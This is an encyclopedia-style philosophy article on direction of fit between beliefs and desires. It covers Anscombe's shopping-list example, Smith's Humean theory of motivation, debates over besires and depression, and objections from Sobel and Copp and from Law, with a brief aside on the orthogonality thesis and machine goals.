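# Direction of fit and whether evidence can correct desires

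## Belief, desire and the two directions of fit

In the philosophy of mind, "direction of fit" refers to a difference between beliefs and desires. Philosophers say that a belief has to fit the world, whereas the world has to fit a desire. Both can match or fail to match the way things are. If it is raining, someone who believes it is raining is right, and someone who wants rain has what she wants. The difference appears when the match fails. If the day is dry, the person who believes it is raining ought to change her mind. The person who wants rain has an unfulfilled desire, but that doesn't mean she ought to change it. If anything has to change, it is the weather.

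Many followers of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume conclude from this that no discovery about the world can show a desire to be mistaken, at least when the person wants the thing for its own sake, because a desire is not an attempt to describe anything. Philosophers disagree about whether this follows, and much of their disagreement is about what the metaphor of fitting means.

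### The shopper and the detective

The usual starting point is an example from *Intention* (1957), a short book by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists will contain the same words. The American philosopher John Searle retold the story in the 1970s in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* and named the items as beans, butter, bacon and bread.

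Suppose the man has margarine in his basket and the word on the list is "butter". If the list is the detective's, the mistake is in the list, and the detective can correct it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". If the list is the shopper's, the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe imagines the shopper's wife pointing this out, and remarks that he would hardly respond by changing the word on the list.

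Altering the shopper's list afterwards would not help, even though the new list would match the basket. The list was meant to guide the buying, and the couple would still have no butter. The detective's list was meant only to match what the man bought, so any change that makes it match again is a complete correction.

In Anscombe's example, the shopper's list may express his own intention or work as an order from his wife. Either way, it stands in the same relation to his purchases, and the detective's record stands in a different one. Anscombe wrote that the mistake lies in the man's performance if the disagreement between the list and his purchases "and this alone" constitutes a mistake, a condition that most retellings drop. As Miracchi and Carter point out in *Refitting the Mirrors*, these words leave room for other errors. The intention itself may be wrong or impossible to carry out,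 and then the intention ought to change.

Kim Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, recalls Anscombe's example of a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford. No shop there sells it, so Anscombe would not say that he made a mistake in performance when he comes home without any. So even in her telling, the plan is sometimes at fault when plan and outcome differ. The slogan that later philosophers took from the story omits this qualification.

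### From shopping lists to states of mind

The phrase "direction of fit" predates the example of the shopper. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1953) used it for a different distinction in *How to Talk*. He imagined a simple language whose only sentences have the form "1227 is a rhombus", with a number to pick out an item and a word for its type. A speaker can use such a sentence to do different things. If someone hands him a specimen and asks what it is, he looks for a name that fits the item. If someone hands him a slide and asks him to find the daphnia (a water flea), he looks for an item that fits the name. Austin called this a difference in direction of fit, and compared it to the difference between fitting a nut with a bolt and fitting a bolt with a nut.

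Both of Austin's speakers, though, are making assertions about how things are, and neither is doing anything like giving an order or expressing a wish. Austin drew another distinction in the same pages, which he called "onus of match", about whether the name or the item has to match the other. The modern idea that one side is at fault seems closer to this than to the distinction he called "direction of fit".

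Searle joined Austin's phrase to Anscombe's example. He wanted to classify speech acts, the things people do in speaking, such as stating, promising and ordering. He counted at least twelve ways in which they differ, and thought direction of fit was one of the three most important. Statements, descriptions and explanations have what he called the word-to-world direction of fit, because the words have to match the world. Requests, commands, vows and promises have the world-to-word direction, because the world has to come to match the words. His test was again whether erasing a word could correct the mistake. A detective who realises that the man bought pork chops can erase "bacon" and write "pork chops", but a shopper who should have bought bacon cannot correct his mistake by changing the list. Searle said it would be very elegant to base the whole classification on this contrast, but admitted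 that he could not.

Speech acts express mental states. Someone who asserts that a drug works expresses a belief, someone who asks for it expresses a desire, and someone who promises to take it expresses an intention. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John (1932–)* (1998), asking how words relate to the world led Searle to ask how the mind relates to it. He came to hold that a speech act's conditions of satisfaction derive from those of the corresponding mental state.

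In Searle's *Intentionality* (1983), the labels became "mind-to-world" for belief and "world-to-mind" for desire and intention. Searle explained the difference in terms of responsibility, in a passage Frost quotes. When a belief turns out wrong, the belief is at fault, "as is shown by the fact that I can correct the situation" by changing the belief. An unfulfilled desire can't be corrected in this way. This is the same test as asking what one would rub out on paper, applied to mental states.

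The new labels are easy to read backwards. "Mind-to-world" means that the mind has to fit the world, so it applies to belief. Frost warns that a reader who takes the phrase to describe a direction of causal influence will apply it to desire, because minds change the world through their desires.

A few years before *Intentionality*, Mark Platts stated the contrast in a form that many later writers quote. In 1979 he credited Anscombe with distinguishing two kinds of mental state, with factual belief the prime example of the first and desire of the second. On this view, beliefs aim at the true; falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, and people should discard false ones. Desires aim at realisation. Being unrealised is not in itself a failing in a desire, and "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit our desires, not vice versa". As Sobel and Copp (2001) note in *Against direction of fit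 accounts of belief and desire*, Platts stated this view without adopting it. He suspected that all desires involve elements of belief, in which case no desire would belong purely to the second kind.

His attribution to Anscombe is open to doubt as well. She wrote about intentions, orders and actions, and desire plays no part in the shopping story. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the comparison as part of her account of practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are intentionally doing without needing to observe themselves. Frost goes further and argues that Anscombe compared a state of mind (a judgement) with something a person does (a performance), not two states of mind with opposite directions of fit.

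Replacing intention with desire makes a difference. Suppose the shopper wants some chocolate, has not put it on the list, and goes home without it. He has made no mistake. A desire does not by itself set a standard that his shopping can fail to meet, and leaving the chocolate in the shop is an error only if he has decided to buy it. Philosophers still disagree about whether Anscombe held some version of the later theory, and the theory could be true even if its founding example was about intention. But the example persuades because the shopper has a settled purpose, and if he had only a wish, it would be much less clear what his mistake was or whether he had made one.

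### Desires, ends and reasons

The remaining terms can be defined with one example. A woman with a bad back wants a painkiller. She wants to be free of the pain, and she believes the tablets in the cabinet will relieve it.

To believe something is to take it to be true. Philosophers use "desire" more broadly than other people do, to mean any state of wanting something or being disposed to bring it about. In the everyday sense, a woman who has to make herself swallow bitter tablets does not want to take them, but in the philosophical sense she does. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes this as a fairly technical usage, in which "desire" simply means a mental state that motivates.

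According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The woman desires relief if she is disposed to go wherever she believes she can get tablets, whether that is the cabinet, the pharmacy or a friend. She may have this disposition without acting on it, for instance while asleep.

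Some rival theories tie desire to pleasure. Others hold that to desire relief is to believe that relief is good, or for relief to appear good. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (2017), Lauria and Deonna list both the motivational conception and the world-to-mind direction of fit among the literature's dogmas. They contrast the motivational conception with the other dominant one, on which desires are positive evaluations. The choice matters because, if wanting relief involves a view of relief as good, something in the desire could be correct or incorrect. The broad definition does not decide between the two conceptions, so it is best to treat it as a starting point.

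The woman wants the tablets only because she believes that they will stop the pain. Her desire for them is instrumental, meaning that she wants them as a means to something else she wants. Her desire to be free of pain is final (some authors say "intrinsic"), meaning that she wants this for its own sake. Now suppose she learns that the tablets are made of sugar. Her belief was false, so she no longer has a reason to want them. She still wants to be free of pain, and she starts looking for something else. A person can also want the same thing in both ways at once. The woman may want relief both for its own sake and in order to sleep, and evidence that she will sleep badly in any case bears only on the second desire.

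Followers of Hume can agree that evidence corrects instrumental desires by correcting the beliefs on which those desires rest. The controversy is about ultimate desires, which do not seem to rest on beliefs about means.

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. If the tablets relieve pain, that is a normative reason for the woman to take them. If she is allergic to them, that is a normative reason not to, even if she doesn't know about the allergy. A motivating reason, in the sense that matters for the argument about direction of fit, is the psychological state that explains why someone acted. The woman's motivating reason is her desire for relief together with her belief that the tablets will bring it. When she swallows the sugar tablets, she has a motivating reason but, placebo effects aside, no normative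 reason to take them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a motivating reason more loosely, as a reason for which someone acts. Philosophers who think such reasons are mental may mean either the mental state (the woman's believing that the tablets work) or its content (that the tablets work).

### Two claims under Hume's name

These terms let us separate two claims that are often made together. The first is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that every motivation to act includes a desire and that belief alone is never enough. The woman's belief that the tablets relieve pain would not get her out of her chair if she had no wish for relief. A penitent who welcomed his pain could share all her beliefs about the tablets and still not take them.

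The Humean theory has more difficulty with a nurse who brings the tablets because she judges that she ought to, and who reports no wish to bring them. Opponents of the theory say that a judgement about what is good or obligatory can move a person without any prior desire. Humeans reply that the nurse must have a desire in the broad sense, to help the patient or to do her duty, even if it doesn't feel like one. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith gave the theory its best-known modern defence, in which he defined direction of fit by what beliefs and desires tend to do.

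The other claim, the Humean thesis about final desires, is that no evidence can by itself make a final desire irrational. The thesis allows that evidence often causes people's desires to change. For example, a man who reads that pain protects the body from injury may stop wanting a life without pain. The thesis implies only that what he read would not have made it irrational for him to keep that desire.

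The words "by itself" also matter, because evidence combined with a second desire can bear on whether to act on the first. Suppose the woman learns that her doctor can track an infection only through her pain. She now has grounds to leave the pain untreated for a day. On the Humean account, this is because she also wants to live, and that desire outweighs her desire to be free of pain. Nothing she has learned shows that her desire to be free of pain is mistaken.

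The Humean theory of motivation does not obviously imply the Humean thesis about final desires. The theory concerns what must be present in someone's mind to explain her action, while the thesis concerns whether her final desires are open to criticism. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, raises the two issues separately, asking whether desire is an entirely different sort of state from belief and whether it has to answer to the considerations of evidence and truth that are relevant to belief. Every inference needs premises, but that does not put premises beyond criticism. Similarly, a philosopher can grant that nobody ever acts without a desire and still maintain that evidence may show some final desires to be mistaken. She might think, for example, that wanting something involves its appearing good, and that such appearances can mislead.

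The converse also seems to fail. Someone may believe that moral judgements can move people by themselves, and still hold that no evidence counts against any final desire a person does have.

A desire-based theory of normative reasons, also inspired by Hume, is distinct from both claims. It is about what makes facts count in favour of actions. On a simple version, the fact that the tablets relieve pain is a reason for the woman to take them because it helps to explain how taking them would get her something she desires. The theory leaves open whether she could have acted without a desire, and whether evidence could count against the desires on which her reasons depend.

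The metaphor of direction of fit connects the theory of motivation with the thesis about final desires. Sobel and Copp call it the most influential modern version of Hume's idea that desires, unlike beliefs, do not represent anything, and both claims may seem to follow from it. A state that only registers how things are seems unable to move anyone to act, so a state of another kind must join it. And if a mismatch between a desire and the world is never a fault in the desire, then discovering the mismatch is no reason to give up the desire. These are separate inferences, and an objection to one may not affect the other.

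The thesis about final desires also bears on whether a very intelligent machine would correct its own goals. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Someone who doubts this may expect such a machine to recognise a foolish goal and drop it, as it would drop a false belief. But if no evidence can by itself make a final desire irrational, and if a machine's goals are enough like desires, then evidence alone would never make it irrational for the machine to keep the goal. The Humean theory of motivation does not imply this, because a machine might need some goal in order to act and still be open to correction about which goal to have.

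## Smith's argument that motivation requires a desire

Philosophers of mind accept the Humean theory of motivation so widely that Michael Smith called it a dogma. Smith argued for it in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and again in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He starts from how people explain why someone acted, and uses the idea of direction of fit to conclude that a desire is always part of the explanation.

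### The thesis P1

Suppose a man opens his fridge, sees that he has run out of milk, and walks to the shop. What he saw doesn't explain the walk unless he also has a desire for milk and some idea of how to get it. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, uses a case like this and notes that someone who knows he is out of milk but doesn't want any more might not go.

Smith's thesis, which he labels P1, generalises from such cases. In it, φ stands for the action and ψ for what the agent wants to do by doing φ. According to P1, something is a person's motivating reason to φ if and only if it consists of a desire to ψ and a suitably related belief that she would ψ if she were to φ. In the example, φ is walking to the shop and ψ is getting milk. The man's motivating reason consists of his desire to get milk and his belief that he would get some if he walked to the shop.

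P1 is a strong claim because the words "consists of" make the desire part of what explains the action. This excludes the view that everyone who acts has some desire to do what she does, but that the desire is only a by-product. On that view, the man's belief that he ought to restock the fridge moved him, and "wanting to" is just our name for being moved.

P1 allows that people sometimes don't act on their motivating reasons. The man may want milk and know where to buy it, but stay in because he is more anxious to finish a letter. Smith says in *The Moral Problem* that a motivating reason explains an action only if other things are equal, since something else can override it (quoted in Bromwich 2009, *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*).

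Even if the man had both the desire and the belief, they may not explain what he did. Perhaps he wanted milk but went to the shop to meet a friend. In his MIT lecture notes, *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Holton (2009) credits the American philosopher Donald Davidson with the point that a desire and a belief explain an action only if they caused it in the right way.

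### Desires as dispositions

Smith argued that a desire need not feel like anything. If a desire were a feeling, P1 would be false, since people do many things without feeling any urge to do them. The man may walk to the shop thinking about his letter and notice no craving. Hunger may be an exception, but not a clear one. Holton points out that when a hungry person is distracted, it is hard to say whether the feeling has gone or she has merely stopped noticing it.

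People can also fail to know what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Smith's example of a vain person who picks a shop because it has a mirror, without ever realising that this is his reason. His ignorance would be odd if his desire were a feeling, but it is easy to explain if the desire is a disposition. He goes where the mirrors are without noticing the pattern, though his friends can see it.

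Feelings also seem unable to explain what a desire is a desire *for*. A desire for milk is about milk, whereas an itch is not about anything, and two desires that feel alike may have different objects. Dispositions explain a desire's object better, because a man who wants milk is disposed to do whatever he believes will get him milk. So Smith treats a desire as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs.

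This may count too many things as desires. Holton mentions Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. He also recalls Anscombe's example of someone who says he wants a pin, is given one, says his wish is gratified, and puts the pin down. The first man has the right disposition, but it sounds wrong to say that he wants the radios on. Perhaps wanting something requires at least taking pleasure in the prospect of it, although Holton adds that psychologists, including Kent Berridge, have found that wanting and liking can occur separately.

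The radio man is a difficult case for Smith. If he wants the radios on, Smith is relying on a very thin notion of wanting. If he doesn't, P1 implies that he has no motivating reason, and Smith must say that he isn't acting intentionally, a controversial claim.

### What beliefs and desires tend to do

Treating desires as dispositions lets Smith replace the metaphor of fitting with a description of how beliefs and desires behave. Suppose a man believes there is milk in the fridge and also wants there to be. When he opens the door and sees none, he stops believing there is milk but still wants there to be some, so he goes to the shop.

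According to Smith, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about that p. Smith takes the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires to be, roughly, this difference in how the same perception affects them.

Smith avoids the word "ought" in this account. Platts had written that beliefs *should* change to fit the world, while Smith claims only that they tend to. Law (2007) explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Smith planned to use beliefs and desires to analyse judgements about what people ought to do, and the analysis would have been circular if his account of beliefs and desires had already relied on the idea of what ought to happen. Smith also offered the account as rough and simplified, which it has to be, since people cling to some beliefs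 against the evidence of their senses and lose interest in some things they can't have.

### From goals to desires

The argument itself has three premises. Following the layout in Gibbons, they are:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

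It follows that to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a desire.

If the man on his way to the shop has a motivating reason for the walk, he is trying to achieve something by it, namely having milk in the fridge. A sleepwalker might take the same route, and a doctor could explain why, but the explanation would not mention any goal of the sleepwalker's. Holton gives another example of a cause that is not a goal. A man's drunkenness may psychologically explain why he thinks that standing on someone's foot is the best way to hurt them, but he did not stand there in order to get drunk or be drunk.

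The fridge is still empty, so the walker's goal and the world do not match. He removes the mismatch by buying milk, not by giving up the goal. His goal persists and disposes him to change the world, which is what premise 2 means by a state that the world must fit, if "must" is understood in Smith's way. On the functional account, such a state is a desire, which is premise 3. So a desire helps to explain his walk, and the same reasoning applies to anything anyone does for a reason.

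Bromwich presents the third claim as a conclusion from the first two, then asks why anyone must accept it. It doesn't follow from them, because someone can agree that motivating reasons involve goals, and that goals are states the world must fit, and still think that some of these states are beliefs.

Even if beliefs are ruled out, desires are not the only states that might motivate action. Hopes, wishes and intentions seem to have the same direction of fit. Smith answered by adopting Davidson's term "pro-attitude" for the whole family and restating the Humean theory in terms of pro-attitudes. Holton warns that Smith cannot go on widening the term. If anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, then every action involves a desire by definition, and the theory is trivial. The theory avoids this only if desires have some features of their own, and then it is a real question whether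 every action involves a state with those features. Intentions may lack them. For one thing, people have a kind of control over what they intend that they don't have over what they want.

Gibbons makes a related complaint about the functional account. When he tries to repair it to avoid counterexamples, he finds very little left except the claim that desires dispose people to act and beliefs do not. That claim may be true, but it is simply the Humean theory, so it can't serve as a premise in an argument for that theory. Few people doubt that desires dispose us to act, so the argument needs to show that beliefs don't, and probably that they can't.

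The complaint seems fair if we consider only the three premises. They clarify what a Humean has to defend, but someone who already suspected that moral beliefs can move people would have no reason to accept premise 3. Pettit (1987) reached a similar verdict in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, within months of Smith's article. He praised the article for clarifying the debate but denied that its arguments would settle it for the Humeans. Smith does have further arguments for premise 3, directed at the possibility that a single state might behave both like a belief and like a desire.

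### Besires

Moral judgements are the main reason to take this possibility seriously. When a woman concludes that it is right to visit her sick brother, she seems to have formed a belief. She can give grounds for it, she may be mistaken, and she would change her mind if she learned that her visits made him worse. But her conclusion also seems to motivate her to visit him. If it does so by itself, at least one belief is also a motive.

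Philosophers call a single state that plays the roles of both belief and desire a "besire". Bromwich defends such a view, on which anyone who believes it is right to do something is motivated to do it. She thinks the word makes the idea sound stranger than it is, and that if she is right, besires are just ordinary moral beliefs.

Smith first argues that besires are impossible, or "plain incoherent". Suppose the man with the fridge were in a single state that was both a belief and a desire that there is milk in the fridge. When he looked inside and saw none, the state would tend to disappear because it is a belief and tend to remain because it is a desire, and no state could do both.

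The argument is persuasive about milk but not about moral judgements. Someone who believes that lying is wrong is disposed not to lie, rather than to make lying wrong. Holton similarly points out that a person who thinks racism is wrong wants there to be less of it, but is not trying to change whether it is wrong. The belief and the disposition have different contents, and Smith's argument depends on treating them as the same. Law attributes a reply of this kind to Little's *Virtue as knowledge* (1997), which proposed that a single mental state may have two contents, each with its own direction of fit.

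We can check the reply against the functional account. The woman's state tends to disappear if she discovers that it isn't right to visit her brother, for instance because her visits harm him. If she notices that she hasn't visited him for a month, the state tends to endure and to lead her to visit him. She can make either discovery without making the other, whereas Smith's contradiction requires a single discovery on which the state would both disappear and endure. Bromwich accepts that a state with both directions of fit towards the same content would be incoherent, but sees no reason why anyone must believe in one.

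Law thinks this concedes too much. He rejects Smith's functional account and holds that a state's direction of fit depends on which norms apply to it. He argues that one state with one content can be subject to several sets of norms. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage it. You ought to give up the belief because the evidence is against it, and you ought to keep it because of the money. These claims don't contradict each other, since the first "ought" concerns evidence and the second concerns your interests.

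The example shows that norms can conflict, but the belief in pixies is not a besire. A desire's direction of fit is supposed to involve changing the world to match the desire, and you have a reason to go on believing in pixies but no reason to bring any into the house. A defender of besires does better to rely on different contents.

But showing that a state can coherently have two directions of fit does not show that a belief can motivate. A Humean may reply that only one of the two directions is dominant, meaning that it explains the state's character and its role in a person's mind. The kind of state (believing, wanting, hoping), rather than what the state is about, seems to determine which direction is dominant. If so, the direction of belief is dominant in the woman's belief that a visit is right, and her belief is as inert as the belief that the fridge is empty.

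Cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements are beliefs, can answer that different directions of fit may be dominant for different purposes. When we want to find out whether the woman's judgement is correct, we compare it with the facts, so the direction of belief is dominant. When she is thinking about what to do, the content of her belief matters more than its being a belief. If she asks herself why she should go, she will think of her brother and what he needs rather than of the fact that she has a certain belief, and his needs are what have authority for her. A belief with this sort of content makes a demand on her as a desire does.

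This lets the cognitivist explain how a moral belief can be both things at once. But the explanation assumes that whatever has authority in someone's practical reasoning can also move her. A Humean will say that the woman may fully recognise the demand and still stay in bed.

### Depression

In his second argument, Smith allows that besires may be coherent but maintains that we have no reason to think anyone has them. In a passage of *The Moral Problem* that Bromwich quotes, Smith says that a believer in besires must hold that the belief-like state and the desire-like state "cannot be pulled apart, not even modally", meaning that there could not be a case of the first without the second. Smith thinks such cases are common. Following the philosopher Michael Stocker, he observes that depression can remove people's motivation without changing their evaluative outlook.

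Suppose the woman becomes depressed. She still says that it is right to visit her brother, and can still explain why, but she has no inclination to go. If her belief and her desire are two states, the depression has removed the desire and left the belief. If they are a single state, she has lost her belief along with her motivation, but she still seems to have the belief.

Bromwich replies that ordinary experience shows only that depressed people *say* they believe they ought to do certain things and are not moved to do them. The dispute is about whether they still fully believe and understand what they say, and Smith asserts without argument that they do. Depression may have impaired the woman's judgement as well as her motivation. Bromwich cites clinical studies in which depressed people have irrational thoughts and take an unduly negative view of themselves, their surroundings and their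 future.

These findings are not enough to support her argument. Someone with too low an opinion of themselves may well believe that they ought to visit their brother, and may reproach themselves bitterly for not going, which would be hard to understand if they had lost the belief. The studies give reason to think that depression distorts some beliefs, but not that it removes this one.

Bromwich also has more to prove than Smith does. She holds that the belief and the motivation never separate, so one possible case in which they do would refute her view. She therefore has to find something wrong with the person's belief in every apparent case. But Smith can't simply declare that a genuine case is possible, since that is what Bromwich denies.

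Smith may have a better defence in his own account of desire. If a desire is a disposition, it can be present while something stops it from showing. As Bromwich remarks in defending her dispositional view of belief, when a glass doesn't break on a foamy surface, nobody concludes that it isn't fragile. Depression might work like the foam, blocking the woman's disposition to visit her brother without removing it. Someone who sees her lying in bed can't tell whether the disposition is blocked or gone, and perhaps she can't tell either, since on Smith's view a desire need not feel like anything. Even if she starts visiting again as soon as the depression lifts, the disposition could have been blocked, or it could have gone and come back.

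Believers in besires could also accept that a moral belief can sometimes exist without motivation. If a belief is a cluster of dispositions, it might survive the loss of one of them. Bromwich considers this view but rejects it. She wants to defend the idea that the motivation is part of the belief, and she thinks this is no longer clear once the belief can exist without it.

Edwards argues in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory* that we must distinguish types of besire to properly assess objections to them, including those of Smith, Simon Blackburn and Nick Zangwill. Smith's two arguments support this claim. His charge of incoherence works only against besires with one content, not those with two. His argument from depression applies to both kinds, but only if the motivation is supposed to be inseparable from the belief.

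### Explanatory economy

Holton suggests that if besires are coherent, Smith's only remaining argument against them is an appeal to Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more kinds of thing than one needs. Everyone already accepts that there are beliefs and desires, so there is no reason to add besires unless they would explain something that beliefs and desires can't.

Smith applies this to a case that suits his opponents, a morally perfect person who reliably does whatever she judges to be right. His explanation of her reliability is plainer than supposing that judging and wanting are a single state in her. She is virtuous, and being virtuous partly means having certain desires, so she has moral beliefs and the desires that go with them. He adds that she could suffer from weakness of will like anyone else, and then she would know what she ought to do and not be moved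 to do it. Bromwich objects that this, like the claim about depression, is asserted without argument.

The appeal to economy is only as good as the explanations that beliefs and desires provide. They easily explain how someone can lose motivation but keep her convictions. They explain less well what happens when people change their minds. If the woman comes to think that her brother would prefer to be alone, she will probably lose her inclination to visit him without anything else having to happen first. We would expect this if the judgement and the inclination were a single state. If they are two, Smith has to explain why the inclination follows the judgement so regularly. In *The Moral Problem* he tries to do this with an account of moral judgement on which rational people come to desire what they judge good.

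Bromwich answers the charge of extravagance by holding that all beliefs can motivate, so she doesn't need an extra kind of state for morality. She starts from the claim, which many philosophers accept, that every belief brings dispositions with it. Her example is Margot, who is supposed to believe that flatback turtles are an endangered marine species. When a colleague asks if she knew that flatbacks were endangered, Margot shakes her head. Later she says that she hadn't realised any marine turtles were dying out, and she starts to read an article about flatbacks without expecting it to mention that they are endangered. It is hard to see in what sense she has the belief.

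A Humean can agree with this. Margot misses an obvious inference and doesn't expect what a believer would expect, but neither failure is a lack of motivation. She also shakes her head, which is an action, but it is puzzling only because Bromwich tells us that Margot has no desire to be dishonest or submissive, and because we assume that she wants to give her colleague a straight answer. Bromwich says that a belief disposes people to act as if it were true. But a conservationist and a poacher who both believe that flatbacks are endangered will act on that belief in very different ways, and the natural explanation is that they want different things. To refute the Humean theory, Bromwich has to show that a belief can lead to some particular action without an independent desire, and the claim that beliefs involve dispositions doesn't show that.

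### Explaining an action and justifying it

Smith's claim that belief never motivates anyone alone is about what must be in a person's mind for her action to have a certain kind of explanation. Whether she has good reason to act is a separate matter. In Holton's example, a man standing on someone's foot wants to hurt the other person and believes that this hurts. P1 is about that desire and that belief, and it doesn't imply anything about whether he should move. Smith (1988) himself distinguished motivating reasons from normative reasons, which he described as norms that govern an agent's beliefs, desires or actions.

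Gibbons doubts that normative and motivating reasons are so easy to separate, and discusses an example of Smith's. Smith wants to buy a Picasso. The painting in front of him is one, but he doesn't know this and nothing suggests that he should. According to Smith, he has a normative reason to buy it, and rationality even requires him to. Gibbons answers that spending that much money on a painting one has no interest in would be obviously irrational. It is reasonable for Smith to keep his money because of how things look from his point of view, and his motivating reasons are part of that point of view. So Gibbons finds it natural to think that motivating reasons explain an action by making it reasonable, at least in the weak sense that the action follows sensibly from the desire and the belief.

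On that understanding, the Humean theory implies that it is never reasonable to act on beliefs alone, but there seem to be counterexamples. Gibbons takes one from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined a person who doesn't want something today but believes she will want it tomorrow. If you don't want milk this evening, but know that you will want some in the morning and won't want to go out for it then, it seems sensible to go to the shop now. Smith responded that you have a normative reason to prepare for tomorrow, but not a motivating one.

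Gibbons can't see why your trip would require a desire. If Smith thinks the trip would otherwise be irrational or unintelligible, he and Gibbons simply disagree about which steps of thought are reasonable. If Smith thinks you have no motivating reason merely because no desire caused the trip, his theory amounts to the claim that reasons that involve desires involve desires.

A Humean will probably insist that you do have a relevant desire this evening, such as a desire to spare yourself trouble in the morning. This is a plausible explanation of why you went, but it doesn't follow that the trip would have been less sensible if you had lacked the desire and gone because of your beliefs about tomorrow. Smith's premises are about what goals are and how certain states tend to behave, so we can't tell from them which actions or desires are reasonable.

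They also leave open how people acquire the desires that move them. The woman may have formed a desire to see her brother only after she concluded that she ought to. P1 could still be true of her visit, even if that conclusion gave her a good reason to acquire the desire, because she had it by the time she set out.

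## Attempts to define direction of fit and their difficulties

Smith's argument needs a literal statement of what it is for a state of mind to fit the world, or for the world to fit a state of mind. He gives a functional account, based on what beliefs and desires tend to do. Other philosophers prefer a normative account, based on what beliefs and desires, or the world, ought to do. Both kinds of account face serious objections. The first objection to Smith's account concerns his use of the word "perception".

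### The perception that there is no milk

On Smith's account, a perception that there is no milk in the fridge tends to remove a belief that there is some, but not a desire for some. Smith has to mention perception because the lack of milk does not by itself change the belief of someone who hasn't looked. So the account needs some further state through which people take in the facts. Sobel and Copp call this the introduced state, and ask what kind of state it is.

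The state Smith calls "a perception with the content that not p" can't be a belief, because he wants to explain what makes a state a belief or a desire, and relying on the notion of belief would make his explanation circular. Nor can it be perceiving *that* there is no milk, since we wouldn't describe someone as perceiving that the road is wet if we learned that she didn't believe it was wet. Smith's phrase avoids this problem, because a person can have a perception with the content that the road is wet and take it to be an illusion.

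Drivers on a hot day often see what look like puddles on the road ahead. An experienced driver who takes this appearance to be an illusion has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. One might object that the appearance must exert some slight pull on her beliefs to count as an appearance of water, but Sobel and Copp reply that there seems to be no such pull. This leaves Smith with a dilemma. If the state that is supposed to drive out a belief itself involves belief, his account is circular, and if it is a mere appearance, his account is false, because people can dismiss appearances.

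The proposal that the introduced state is a perception that counts as evidence that not-p is also circular. The perception won't affect what a person believes unless she takes it as evidence, and to take something as evidence is to believe that it counts in favour of a conclusion.

Sobel and Copp also consider letting the introduced state be any state with the content that not-p. A state might then count as a belief if some state with the opposite content tends to drive it out. A belief that it is dry tends to drive out a belief that it is raining, but a desire for rain seems to survive both the belief that it is dry and a desire for dry weather, since people often knowingly have conflicting desires. However, this test would also count some intentions and desires as beliefs. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit Paris, and someone who becomes contented with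 never having seen Paris tends to lose the desire to see it.

The charge of circularity would matter less if Smith were not trying to define belief and desire. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone read him as not attempting a definition, but Sobel and Copp point out that Smith offers his conception of desire to answer the question of what a desire is. A functionalist might do better to define belief, desire and perception together, by their effects on one another and on what people do. Such a definition need not be circular in a damaging way. But the difference between belief and desire would then lie in everything the two states do, including their roles in inference, and their responses to a contrary perception would be only a small part of it. Sobel and Copp think that a plausible functionalism would take this broader form, and that the phrase "direction of fit" would not describe it well.

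### Stubborn believers and a fickle fan

Even if Smith could say what the perception is, some beliefs don't seem to give way to it. Sobel and Copp imagine Fred, who sees black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but is still sure it won't rain. Nicole accepts that the existence of evil makes it appear that there is no God, but is still sure that there is one. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 and won't change his mind, whatever appears to him. All three beliefs persist as Smith says desires do, yet it would be absurd to conclude that Fred, Nicole and Jim only *wish* these things were true.

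Not all these cases involve bad reasoning. Frost gives the example of a long-trusted friend who appears to be guilty of something. One's first impulse is to look for reasons to doubt the appearances, and that may be the right response.

Smith can reply that he said only that beliefs *tend* to disappear. Law develops this reply by comparing belief to sugar, which is still soluble even when it doesn't dissolve because the water is already saturated with it. Likewise, every belief might have a disposition to give way to contrary perceptions, even if something sometimes stops the disposition from showing, as pride perhaps does with Fred's belief about the weather. Smith can't settle for the weaker claim that *most* beliefs have the disposition, because some other feature would then have to make the rest beliefs, and that feature would be the real definition.

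Law thinks the reply fails because for some beliefs there is no reason to think the disposition exists. He describes drawing two parallel lines of equal length on the board for his students and checking them with a metre-stick. When he adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, the lines look unequal, but he still believes they are equal. If his knowledge of the illusion interferes, as the dissolved sugar does, then the disposition shows itself only in people who trust the perception, and to trust a perception is to believe what it presents. Defending the word "tends" in this way therefore seems to bring back the circularity.

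There are also desires that don't persist. In Sobel and Copp's example, Sue says she supports the 49ers, an American football team, but her friends have noticed that her loyalties follow recent results. She wants the 49ers to do well, but stops wanting this when they start doing badly. By Smith's test, her support looks like a belief that they will win. She may really want to support whichever team wins, but she can satisfy that desire only by supporting a particular team. If she supports the 49ers, she must want them to win, even if that desire won't last through a defeat.

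Law also gives a more serious example, drawn from the work of the economist Amartya Sen. Sen found that Indian women typically rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. He suggests that the women were content with poor health because they knew that health care was less available to them. Law interprets this as a case in which the women lost their desire for good health care because they knew they would not receive it.

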